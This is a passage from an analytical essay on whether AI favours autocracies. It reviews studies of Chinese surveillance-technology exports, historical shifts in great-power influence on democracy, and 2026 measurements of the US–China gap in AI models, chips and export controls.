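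Companies' secrecy about deals could also distort these figures. If American companies kept quiet about selling to dictators, China's tilt would look larger than it is. Beraja and colleagues get similar results when they compare China with all other countries except the United States, but companies in those countries may keep quiet about such sales too. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, cite reports that private Israeli companies sold spying software to several authoritarian governments, including Bahrain's and Nicaragua's. Chinese companies are also secretive about deals, which would make China's tilt look smaller than it is. In Mauritius, a Huawei contract required the police to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it.

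### Purchases in years of unrest

Chinese police buy more facial recognition after local unrest, and the trade study tests for the same pattern across countries. In less democratic countries, one standard deviation more unrest goes with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of buying surveillance AI from China that year. The lowest estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The others, which allow for each country's own trend over time, are just significant at the 5% level. Purchases don't rise in the years before the unrest or in the two years after it. In years of unrest, mature democracies don't buy more Chinese surveillance AI, and less democratic countries don't buy more of China's other frontier technology.

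Beraja and colleagues think the unrest probably causes the purchases. That is plausible, but yearly data can't show which came first. The measure of unrest is also loose, since it counts news reports of sanctions, investigations and expressions of disapproval along with protests and violence.

It isn't clear that rulers facing unrest want Chinese AI in particular. The study finds no significant rise in purchases from the United States in years of unrest, but those estimates are positive and very imprecise, so it could have missed a rise.

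### What happens to the buyers' elections

The study then tests whether countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest became less democratic. For 46 less democratic countries, it compares the number of Chinese AI deals in years of high unrest with the change in an index of election quality from 2005–2007 to the end of the 2010s. The index covers, for example, whether the opposition could run, whether the media favoured the incumbent and whether voting was peaceful.

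An increase of one standard deviation in these deals is associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 on the index. That is large, given that the index's standard deviation among less democratic countries is about 0.6. Mature democracies that bought Chinese AI in years of unrest show no consistent change.

The AI may not have caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to increase his control might harass the opposition, rig the next election and buy cameras, all for the same reason. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the imports and the decline may both result from a move towards greater control. They find that less democratic countries also buy more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, while Chinese construction and infrastructure investment doesn't change.

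Two other results make it harder to blame Chinese technology. Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest are associated with a decline about as large, though the estimate is less precise. And the estimated decline shrinks to about 0.2, far from statistically significant, when the analysis counts only "smart city" deals, in which governments are the explicit buyers. If surveillance itself were damaging elections, the damage should be easiest to see in these deals.

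The study also provides some direct evidence on whether autocracy lasts. Of the 21 less democratic countries that bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. But with only six transitions, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. And rulers determined to stay in power may have bought more AI.

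### The same equipment in different regimes

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) studies how governments use Chinese technology. It uses data on 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Most of the money went to communications, including ordinary telecoms networks and surveillance equipment.

Countries that receive Huawei's equipment are poorer and more populous than those that don't, and they get more Chinese aid. Carter and Carter therefore use countries without Huawei projects to predict how much digital repression each recipient would have had without the equipment, then compare the prediction with what happened. The method allows for projects that start in different years and take several years to have an effect.

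Carter and Carter find that Huawei's projects in autocracies were followed by more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and punishment of people for what they posted online, but they find none of these effects in democracies. They also find that expanding digital infrastructure in general is not associated with more digital repression, so more people getting online does not by itself explain the results in autocracies.

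The prediction can still be wrong if a government buys the equipment because it has just decided to become more repressive. In that case, some of the extra repression would have happened with another supplier's equipment, or with none.

Uganda and Costa Rica show that technology from the same supplier, Huawei, can have different results. In Uganda, the police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. According to press reports that Carter and Carter cite, Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them read his encrypted messages and track his location. Only three countries received more Huawei technology than Costa Rica. When its president quietly set up a unit that collected citizens' confidential data, prosecutors raided his offices and senior officials resigned. He then closed the unit.

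The two trade studies seem to disagree about who gets Chinese technology. Carter and Carter find that autocracies are no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects, after controlling for population, income and Chinese aid. They suggest that facial recognition differs from telecoms equipment, which nearly every government wants. If they are right, we can infer little about Beijing's political aims from most of Huawei's foreign sales.

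Erie and Streinz (2021), in *The Beijing Effect*, argue that China influences how other countries govern data by supplying their digital infrastructure, but they dispute the common view that it also exports its values and system of government. *Techno-Authoritarianism*, from the American think tank CSIS, is also sceptical of the warning that China is "exporting authoritarianism". It notes that American commentators once expected satellite television and the internet to bring down the Chinese Communist Party. The party instead adapted the technology to its own purposes, and there is no obvious reason why a democracy couldn't do the same with Chinese cameras.

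These skeptics and the two statistical studies agree more than their titles suggest. Beraja and colleagues say that China's rise may "enhance and beget more autocracies abroad", but their results support the claim that it strengthens existing autocracies much better than the claim that it creates new ones. Carter and Carter likewise conclude that Huawei's transfers may mainly strengthen existing autocracies. Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg, in *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age*, argue that the more repressive a regime is offline, the larger the share of foreign investment in its internet infrastructure that comes from other autocracies. In their account, rulers who already want to repress choose these investors because they hinder online repression less than other foreign investors do.

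Technology doesn't determine how repressive an autocracy is, either. Daminov compares 83 non-democratic regimes and notes that some with advanced technology seldom use covert repression, while some with backward technology use it a lot.

Weak democracies are probably the countries most at risk of becoming autocracies with the help of imported technology, because their courts and legislatures might not stop a president the way Costa Rica's prosecutors did. The trade study can't isolate this risk because it groups weak democracies with autocracies.

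### Do digitally repressive autocracies last longer?

In their 2020 article "The Digital Dictators", Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argued that technology was making dictatorships more durable. Democracy Digest reports their finding that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since. If these are averages and the breakdown rate was constant within each period, about 10% of dictatorships broke down each year in the first period and about 4% in the second.

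Digital tools spread after 2000, but other things changed too. When the Cold War ended, many weak autocracies lost their foreign patrons and had to allow democratic reforms, so those that survived may already have been sturdier before digital tools spread. Coups also became rarer, and social media censorship is unlikely to be the reason.

The same three researchers tested the idea more carefully in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*. They combined experts' ratings of six practices, such as monitoring social media and shutting down the internet, into an index for 2000 to 2017. They looked at what happened when a dictatorship's score changed, using the previous year's score because a regime's fall can itself change the ratings. In Tunisia, for instance, experts recorded much less digital repression in 2011, after protesters overthrew Ben Ali.

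Frantz and colleagues found that more digital repression lowered the risk of protest. They also found some evidence linking it to longer-lasting dictatorships, but the association was small and statistically insignificant. Their data cover less than two decades, in which few regimes fell, so they could have missed a real effect. Even so, their result is much weaker evidence that technology keeps dictators in power than the jump from ten years to 25. Their index also measures digital repression in general, including methods that don't require AI, such as internet shutdowns.

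Cambodia's government temporarily blocked Facebook after the disputed 2013 election and later created a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online. The number of anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against protesters, so we can't tell from this case whether the online controls or the force reduced the protests.

Dictatorships generally use both digital and physical repression. Frantz and colleagues found that regimes that increased digital repression also relied more on torture and imprisonment. This is evidence against the idea that surveillance will soon let rulers do without people to carry out their orders, since a regime that locks up more opponents needs more jailers.

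Their figures weaken the skeptics' argument that surveillance of the public matters little because coups are the main danger to dictators. Of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests 16%. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%, about the same share as elections. Carter and Carter report a similar shift in sub-Saharan Africa, where popular pressure, including elections and term limits, accounted for 25% of autocrats' exits before 1990 and 68% afterwards.

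AI that suppresses public opposition would therefore protect a regime more today than Svolik's older data on dictators' exits suggest. If it prevented a quarter of the breakdowns that now come from protests and elections, the half-life of a regime with a 5% yearly risk of breakdown would rise from 13.5 years to about 15. If it prevented all of them, the half-life would be about 25 years, still far from permanent.

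### Opponents have the technology too

Feldstein, whose bibliography was the starting point for the trade study, has since looked at how both rulers and their opponents use AI. In their introduction to a set of essays, *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China and Russia, but also in the United States and Italy.

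They think the spread of AI is a big part of the reason. In 2021 a small number of repressive states, led by China, were the main users. AI has since become much cheaper to run, and security services in poorer countries can now use it to search messages, bank records and drone footage faster than their staff could. The scores can't confirm this explanation, because they also cover internet shutdowns and disinformation. If the explanation is right, rulers will depend less on any one foreign supplier, especially when they can run open-weight models themselves.

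Feldstein and Joshi also see reasons for hope. In Hungary, they write, exposing corruption and reaching voters outside the state-controlled media helped defeat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters organised through social media and forced their leaders from office.

These cases show that rulers with digital tools can still lose power, but they are weak evidence about AI. Protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh relied on smartphones and social media, which people were already using to organise revolts in 2011. Hungary still had an election that the opposition could win. Of the three countries, only Bangladesh appears as a current dictatorship in Frantz and colleagues' data, which end in 2017.

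Journal of Democracy's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) argues that activists are learning to use AI to compete with governments on more equal terms. A group of five volunteers might well gain more from cheap digital labour than a ministry with thousands of staff, but the ministry can also arrest the volunteers.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a game-theory model in which a government decides how much to spend on preventing protest based on what it expects its opponents to do, and they plan around its expected response. If AI made activists better at organising, a government might respond by arresting more of them before they can protest. There could then be fewer protests even if more people were ready to join one.

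## Historical evidence: what past shifts in world power did to democracy

Great powers have used force to spread their own kind of government. In 1849 a Russian army helped Austria crush a revolution in Hungary. A century later, Soviet troops kept communist parties in power across Eastern Europe, while the United States and its allies rebuilt West Germany as a democracy. An autocracy that used AI to overtake the democracies might likewise impose its kind of government on smaller countries. The political scientists Carles Boix and Seva Gunitsky have tested how closely regime changes in other countries follow the rise and fall of great powers.

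### Who dominates the international order

Richer countries are more often democracies. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, asks whether great powers can strengthen or break that link, using data on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000. His basic equation is:

democracy = *β*₁ × (democracy ten years earlier) + *β*₂ × log(income per person ten years earlier) + country effect + year effect

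Democracy here is the Polity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, and the year effect removes anything that happened to all countries at once. A positive *β*₂ means countries tend to become more democratic after their incomes rise.

Boix then lets the effect of income differ between four kinds of international order. The table converts his estimates into the change in a country's score associated with a doubling of its income.

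| International order | Years | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic powers dominate | 1918–32 and 1991–2000 | +0.12 |
| Democratic and autocratic blocs compete | 1933–90 | +0.07 |
| Alliances mix democracies and autocracies | 1849–1917 | +0.06 |
| Autocratic powers dominate | up to 1848 | −0.02 |

The bottom row covers the Holy Alliance of Russia, Austria and Prussia, which agreed in 1820 to reverse revolutions in other states, by force if necessary. Austrian troops put down liberal revolts in Naples and Piedmont the next year. Boix thinks a dominant autocracy has reason to do this because a dictator who owes his position to it is a more dependable ally than an electorate, and because a nearby democracy could shelter the autocracy's opponents.

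This row describes the conditions most like a world led by an AI-rich autocracy. It is also the least reliable row, because Boix has only 74 observations from before 1850, when hardly any country was democratic or rich.

The evidence from the Cold War is better. Soviet control lowered a country's score by almost 0.2. Between the world wars, three-quarters of countries with incomes above $3,000 per person (in 1996 dollars) were democracies. During the Cold War fewer than half were, and the share rose to about 60% soon after the Soviet Union fell.

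The effect of American influence on democracy abroad depended on whether the United States had a rival. Democracies allied with it broke down less often than others overall, but not during the Cold War. Washington feared that a poor democracy might fall to revolutionaries and join the Soviet side, so it often preferred a friendly dictator. Even if China never took the lead, a long contest over AI could have a similar effect if the United States came to care less about whether its allies were democratic.

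### Sudden rises and falls

Gunitsky argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that democracy, fascism and communism all spread in bursts after "hegemonic shocks", his term for abrupt changes in the ranking of great powers. His book *Aftershocks* (2017) covers four of them: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Soviet collapse.

He identifies three ways a shock changes regimes elsewhere. First, a victorious power can coerce other countries into adopting its system, and occupying them is easier and seems more legitimate just after a great war. Second, a rising power can use patronage, offering trade, aid and protection to governments it likes, while a declining power can no longer support its clients. Third, countries imitate regimes that seem to succeed. People abroad can't easily tell how well a regime works in normal times, but a war or depression shows them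 which regimes cope and which fail.

An autocracy with the best AI could spread autocracy in three ways. It might threaten its neighbours, or give friendly rulers cheap access to its models. Other countries might also copy it because it was successful, even if it did nothing to encourage them.

Gunitsky's statistical test uses about 7,000 yearly observations of countries between 1900 and 2000. He measures the power of the United States, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union by each one's share of the leading states' combined strength. *Robustness Checks*, the article's online supplement, shows that other countries tended to become more democratic after the American share rose, and less democratic after the German or Soviet share rose. The American result also holds when he measures power by national output.

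The average effects are small. If the shares run from 0 to 1, as they appear to, a rise of 10 percentage points in the American share over five years goes with a gain of about 0.2 points on Polity's 21-point scale. An equal Soviet rise goes with a loss of about 0.5 points, and an equal German rise with a loss of 0.6. In a world of 150 countries, the average would rise by 0.2 if two countries moved from −7 to +8 and the rest stayed the same. A power shift might therefore transform a few countries and leave most unchanged.

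The results probably also look more certain than they are. Every country has the same value for American power in a given year, so the 7,000 observations contain only about 100 different values, and only a few years had large changes. Gunitsky's margins of error account for similarities between years in the same country, but not between countries in the same year. The German estimate is the weakest. It rests on about 520 observations and is not statistically significant in one of the two versions in the supplement.

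### Germany's rise in the 1930s

Germany never overtook the United States in power during the 1930s, as Kyle Lascurettes points out in a set of reviews of Gunitsky's book by Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*. But it did gain prestige, because its economy recovered impressively while many people blamed the Depression on the American system. Germany also spent years encouraging fascist movements abroad and expanding its economic influence before it began invading other countries.

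*International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe* (2016) argues that foreign examples did more damage to democracy than direct pressure from great powers. These examples encouraged extremists, and alarmed governments then either restricted freedoms to stop them or lost power to them. The damage depended heavily on local conditions. The study identifies ten countries, including Britain, France, Switzerland and the Scandinavian states, where conditions such as wealth and earlier experience of democracy were favourable. None of the ten abandoned democracy before German armies began to arrive in 1940.

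Germany's rise doesn't explain the earlier failures of democracy either. Mussolini took power in Italy in 1922, and soldiers overthrew elected governments in Poland, Portugal and Lithuania in 1926, seven years before Hitler became chancellor. These countries were already vulnerable, and Hitler's success added to a decline that had already begun.

### The wave after 1945

The Second World War strengthened both a democracy, the United States, and an autocracy, the Soviet Union, and each spread its own system. The Soviet Union relied mainly on occupation. The United States and its allies also occupied defeated countries, but in much of Western Europe American influence came through money. Gunitsky treats the Marshall Plan, which paid for reconstruction, as the clearest case of a great power persuading other countries to choose its type of regime.

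The democratic wave soon gave way to reversals during the Cold War. Boix finds that only 30–40% of countries were democracies between 1960 and 1990, compared with more than 40% in 1920, when the United States was much less involved abroad. This is partly because many poor colonies had become independent, and poor countries are less often democratic. Still, the comparison shows that democracy won't necessarily spread just because one of the world's two strongest states is a democracy.

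### The wave after the Soviet collapse

By the end of the century, almost two-thirds of countries were democracies. All three of Gunitsky's channels help explain the change. Soviet leaders stopped using force to protect communist governments in Eastern Europe, African rulers lost a patron that had paid for their support, and communism no longer looked like a system worth copying.

However, the order of events is a problem for the theory. Lascurettes notes that the Soviet Union still ranked above the United States in the mid-1980s on the index of national strength that Gunitsky uses. Its score fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after the Eastern European regimes had collapsed, and losing those allies was part of what weakened it. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet domestic reforms caused the shock, but replies that the shock changed other countries' regimes, whatever its cause.

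Some of the new democracies also owed little to the collapse. Portugal, Spain and Greece left dictatorship in the 1970s, and South Korea and Taiwan began to democratize in the late 1980s. In Boix's account, the United States encouraged these changes because the countries had grown rich enough for democracy to be stable.

### Reversals, and what they imply for permanence

All of these waves partly or wholly reversed. Nearly all the new democracies created after the First World War had failed by 1940. Political scientists count the transitions after the Soviet collapse as part of a longer "third wave" that began in southern Europe in the 1970s. Haggard and Kaufman's *Democratization During the Third Wave* reports that the number of democracies grew overall during that wave, but a small and steady number of countries returned to autocracy. It also reports that many transitions late in the wave,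 perhaps most, led to regimes that held elections but allowed the opposition little room. Gunitsky traces the pattern back to the late eighteenth century and regards at least partial reversal as inevitable. A shock pushes countries into democracy before they have the institutions or wealth to sustain it, and many return to autocracy once the pressure fades.

The twentieth-century cases don't support the conclusion that a wave of autocracy would fade in the same way. In his reply to the reviewers in Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky says that foreign powers overturned the fascist wave and that force upheld the communist one. The fascist powers lost a world war, and communism in Eastern Europe lasted for about 40 years, until the leaders in Moscow stopped defending it. History therefore provides no example of what happens to a wave of autocracy when its patron neither loses a war nor withdraws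 its support, which is the situation in which AI is supposed to make autocracy permanent.

The Cold War gives some idea of how much a great power can slow the end of autocracy. Of 70 countries that Boix counts as non-democratic in 1960, 54 were still non-democratic in 1990. About 0.9% left autocracy each year, which implies a half-life of 80 years. Five of the 16 that left did so only when the Soviet Union was collapsing. Without them, the rate would have been about 0.6% and the half-life about 120 years. These figures make autocracy look too stable, because they count a country that became a democracy and then reverted before 1990 as one that never changed. They also measure how long countries stayed autocratic, not how long any one dictatorship lasted. Even so, they suggest that a favourable balance of power can sustain autocracy for generations without AI, though not for the centuries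 that lock-in would require.

Autocracies can survive the collapse of a foreign patron. Communist parties still rule Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea, which all once depended heavily on Soviet help.

### Whether an AI shift would resemble these

Four shocks in a century are very few to derive a rule from, and none of them resulted from a new civilian technology. Two came with world wars and one with the worst depression of modern times. Any of these three events could have destroyed democracies or discredited dictatorships even if the ranking of the great powers had stayed the same.

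China's growth so far has also been gradual, whereas Gunitsky's theory is about sudden change. He says his theory won't apply to this century if there are no sudden great-power crises. David Edelstein, the other reviewer, suggests that nuclear weapons may have made such crises less likely, and that a power shift without a war might leave no obvious winner for others to follow or obey.

AI could make a shift in power more abrupt. One country's output or military strength could jump ahead within a few years if growth sped up the way Davidson describes, and other governments would then face something closer to Gunitsky's shocks. But Gunitsky's measure of power was designed for an industrial age and gives weight to iron and steel production and the number of soldiers, so a country could gain a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare with little change in its score.

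Much would also depend on what China wanted if it became the leading power. Gunitsky writes that a rising China has mostly preferred business deals to promoting its own type of regime abroad. He doubts this restraint will last, because it did not last in other rising powers.

### Can autocracies stay rich and inventive?

A shift of power towards autocracies might reverse itself if autocracy were bad for growth. The strongest evidence that autocracy hurts growth is a 2019 study by Acemoglu and his co-authors, which found, as von Knebel reports, that output per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes a democracy. That is a large gain for the people who live there, but spread over 25 years it adds only 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. An autocracy that gained several points a year from leading in AI would more than make up for that.

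Boix's results are less favourable to democracy. He found that a country's past level of democracy did not significantly help predict its later income. Legal and political limits on the ruler did, but only at the 10% significance level. If these limits matter more for growth than elections do, an autocracy might keep much of the benefit by protecting investors and letting courts settle business disputes. It would risk losing that benefit whenever one person took all power.

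The evidence on innovation is just as mixed. The Popper hypothesis, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, is that democracies are better at innovating because their people can criticise and experiment freely. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study by Wang and others, covering 132 countries over 37 years, that found autocracies were generally less innovative in technology. He also cites studies from 2017 and 2024 that found no such link.

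Some autocracies have reached the technological frontier. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in 1961. Imperial Germany had an elected parliament, but the emperor chose the chancellor, so voters could not remove the government. Before the First World War, German companies dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, and in 1913 one of them opened the first factory to make ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air.

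These successes had different causes. The Soviet state concentrated its best engineers on a few goals and could see whether a rocket had reached orbit. It did much worse with computers and consumer goods, which have to suit millions of users. German chemistry depended on competing private companies and excellent universities, and the Nazi dictatorship later drove many of the country's best scientists abroad.

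Building a frontier model is more like the Soviet rocket programme, since it takes a lot of money and a concentrated team, and tests can measure much of the progress. Applying AI across a whole economy is more like the tasks Soviet planners failed at. But China's economy has private companies and competition, which the Soviet economy lacked, so the Soviet failure is a poor guide to China's prospects.

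### Does wealth make autocracies democratic?

AI might undermine autocracy by making autocracies rich. Boix reports that in 1999, 94% of countries with incomes above $10,000 per person (in 1996 dollars) held free and competitive elections, compared with 18% of those below $2,000. This could mean wealth leads to democracy, or that some countries were well placed to achieve both.

Acemoglu and other co-authors argued for the second explanation in 2008. They allowed for permanent differences between countries and found that, between 1960 and 2000, those whose incomes grew did not become more democratic as a result. Boix replies that their period is too short, since most rich countries were already democracies by 1960. Using ten-year data from 1820 to 2000, he estimates *β*₂ at 0.124. A country's score also depends on its score ten years earlier, with *β*₁ at 0.374, so the effect builds up over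 time to 0.124 / (1 − 0.374), or about 0.2 for each unit of log income. Doubling income adds 0.69 units, and so eventually raises the score by about 0.14. (Boix gives 0.2 for a doubling, which treats it as a full unit.)

He also tries to show that income causes democracy. In one method, he predicts each country's later income from its income in 1850, when income and democracy were almost unrelated. This is clever but not conclusive, because the countries that were rich in 1850 were mostly in Western Europe and North America, and they may have become democratic for reasons largely unrelated to income.

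Even if Boix is right, the effect of income on democracy is unreliable. He finds a clear effect between 1850 and 1920 and after 1975, but none in the 55 years between. The effect also fades as countries get richer. Above $10,000 per person, more income makes existing democracies safer but doesn't make a transition to democracy more likely. China has probably passed that level, so further growth from AI might do little to democratize it.

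Wealth from AI may also be less likely to lead to democracy. Boix, like von Knebel, thinks growth leads to democracy by reducing inequality, creating an educated workforce and making wealth easier to move abroad. AI that replaced workers could make a country rich without reducing inequality or creating an educated workforce. In Boix's data, countries that rely heavily on oil exports are less likely to become democracies, which supports the comparison with oil states.

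Growth can also take a long time to affect politics. Treisman argues that dictators who promote growth to stay in power often prepare their countries for a jump to democracy after they have gone. Long-serving rulers are seldom reformers, because reformers tend either to democratize or to lose office quickly. If this is right, a rich autocracy is most vulnerable when its leader departs, and an AI system that secured the succession would remove that opportunity to democratize.

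#### Opening the economy

In the 1980s and 1990s, many Western economists and officials hoped that free markets would weaken dictatorships. Governments that sold state companies and opened their borders to trade would control fewer jobs and loans, and citizens who no longer depended on the state could afford to oppose it. The political scientist José Kaire examines why this often failed in his book *The Road to Repression*. In an interview that Fortune republished, Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, says that about half of autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies. (Later in the interview he says "most".)

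Kaire's explanation is that the ruler's allies, such as party officials and generals, fear that new business owners will gain influence at their expense. A ruler who needs these allies' support reassures them by cracking down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents had tolerated an opposition for years, Kaire says, but cracked down on it to compensate their party for economic reforms that threatened its position. A ruler has less need to do this when the allies are weak.

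The theory helps explain why trade with the West did not democratize every autocracy, though an interview can only summarise the statistics behind the theory. Some of the repression might have happened anyway, because governments often open their economies during a crisis, when they also face more protest.

Kaire thinks AI could have a different effect in China. A new source of wealth lets a leader bring in new allies. Xi Jinping has placed oversight of AI with a commission led by one of his closest associates, and the state has promoted AI companies that follow his priorities and disciplined entrepreneurs who are more independent. If the industry produces a wealthy class that owes its success to Xi, he would depend less on the party's established elite. Kaire says it is too early to know how far this will go.

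## Current measurements: chips, models, money and adoption by regime type

China has most of the AI capability that autocracies hold. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes it as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs working at the frontier. Whether AI is now shifting power toward autocracies therefore depends mainly on how China compares with the United States and its allies, and whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

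### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, the time since an American model first matched today's best Chinese one. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, compares open-weight models with closed ones and lists the results by date. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

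Two government bodies also test Chinese models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and later a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute measures how well models carry out cyberattacks, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

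| Tester | Published | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
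| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

The trend is unclear. AISI's range is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but Epoch's overall lag rose slightly. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at 6.5 months across dozens of tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could widen to up to 9 months.

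The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a capability score *c* and each task a difficulty *d*, so that the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *c*)/400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this formula, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. But V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, about as well as GPT-5.5, because the contests are too easy to show the difference between them. On PortBench, a test that CAISI keeps private, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

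Developers can't train on a private test, even by accident. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its tests before it saw the scores.

The AI newsletter Interconnects objects that a few tests, including PortBench, have a huge influence on CAISI's overall score. It also notes that both CAISI and Epoch run models in a simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers trained them to use. This could hide strengths on either side.

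Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and the best American model scored 83.4. The gap was 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

The lag also covers only American models that Chinese ones have already matched. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Google's browser software, while the strongest American models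 did so 20 times on average. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model equal to Mythos "within months", so by this measure the lag was already about seven months and growing.

However, a model behind the frontier can still be very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. An autocracy whose models are six months behind the frontier could develop such attacks too.

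### The American lead in chips

Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's "GPU cluster performance", roughly the processing power of AI data centres, and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio in late 2026 at about 16 to 1, but the two figures may cover different chips, so the American advantage has not necessarily tripled.

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow even though this percentage falls. If Nvidia tripled its production between those years, Huawei's would rise by half. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chip companies and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

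Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter export controls, so its figures need checking, and some of them are inconsistent. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told senators in December on Anthropic's behalf that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made about a hundred times as many of them. These numbers would put Chinese output at about 0.25% of American output, a sixteenth of the 4% forecast for Huawei, though China is far behind on either figure.

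Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That is less than 80,000 Hours' estimate of the advantage today, so the two estimates must measure different things.

The United States has a surprisingly small lead in models given its large advantage in chips. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates, more compute and better algorithms together make effective compute grow about 13.5-fold a year (4.5 × 3). At that rate, a country with the same algorithms and a sixteenth of the compute would be about 13 months behind (ln(16)/ln(13.5) years), which is about twice the measured lag.

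Chinese labs may have closed the rest of the gap by using a larger share of their chips for training, or by using American chips and models in ways the estimates don't capture. Public tests may also make their models look better than they are.

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so a war over Taiwan could destroy much of the supply. China would also lose access to those factories, but it already gets less from them.

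### How export controls work, and where they leak

The Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence for China partly by their "total processing performance" (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

Export controls on chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and China cannot legally buy them. Without them, Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers. The factories also cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

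Smuggling is one way around the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Tom's Hardware article *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* also reports that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips were found in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

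Renting restricted chips has been easier than smuggling them, because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

Chinese labs can also save compute by training on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accuses them of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale. Jeffrey Ding's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, disputes the assumption that Chinese labs depend on distillation.

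#### The new rule on renting

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting large-scale rental of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s.

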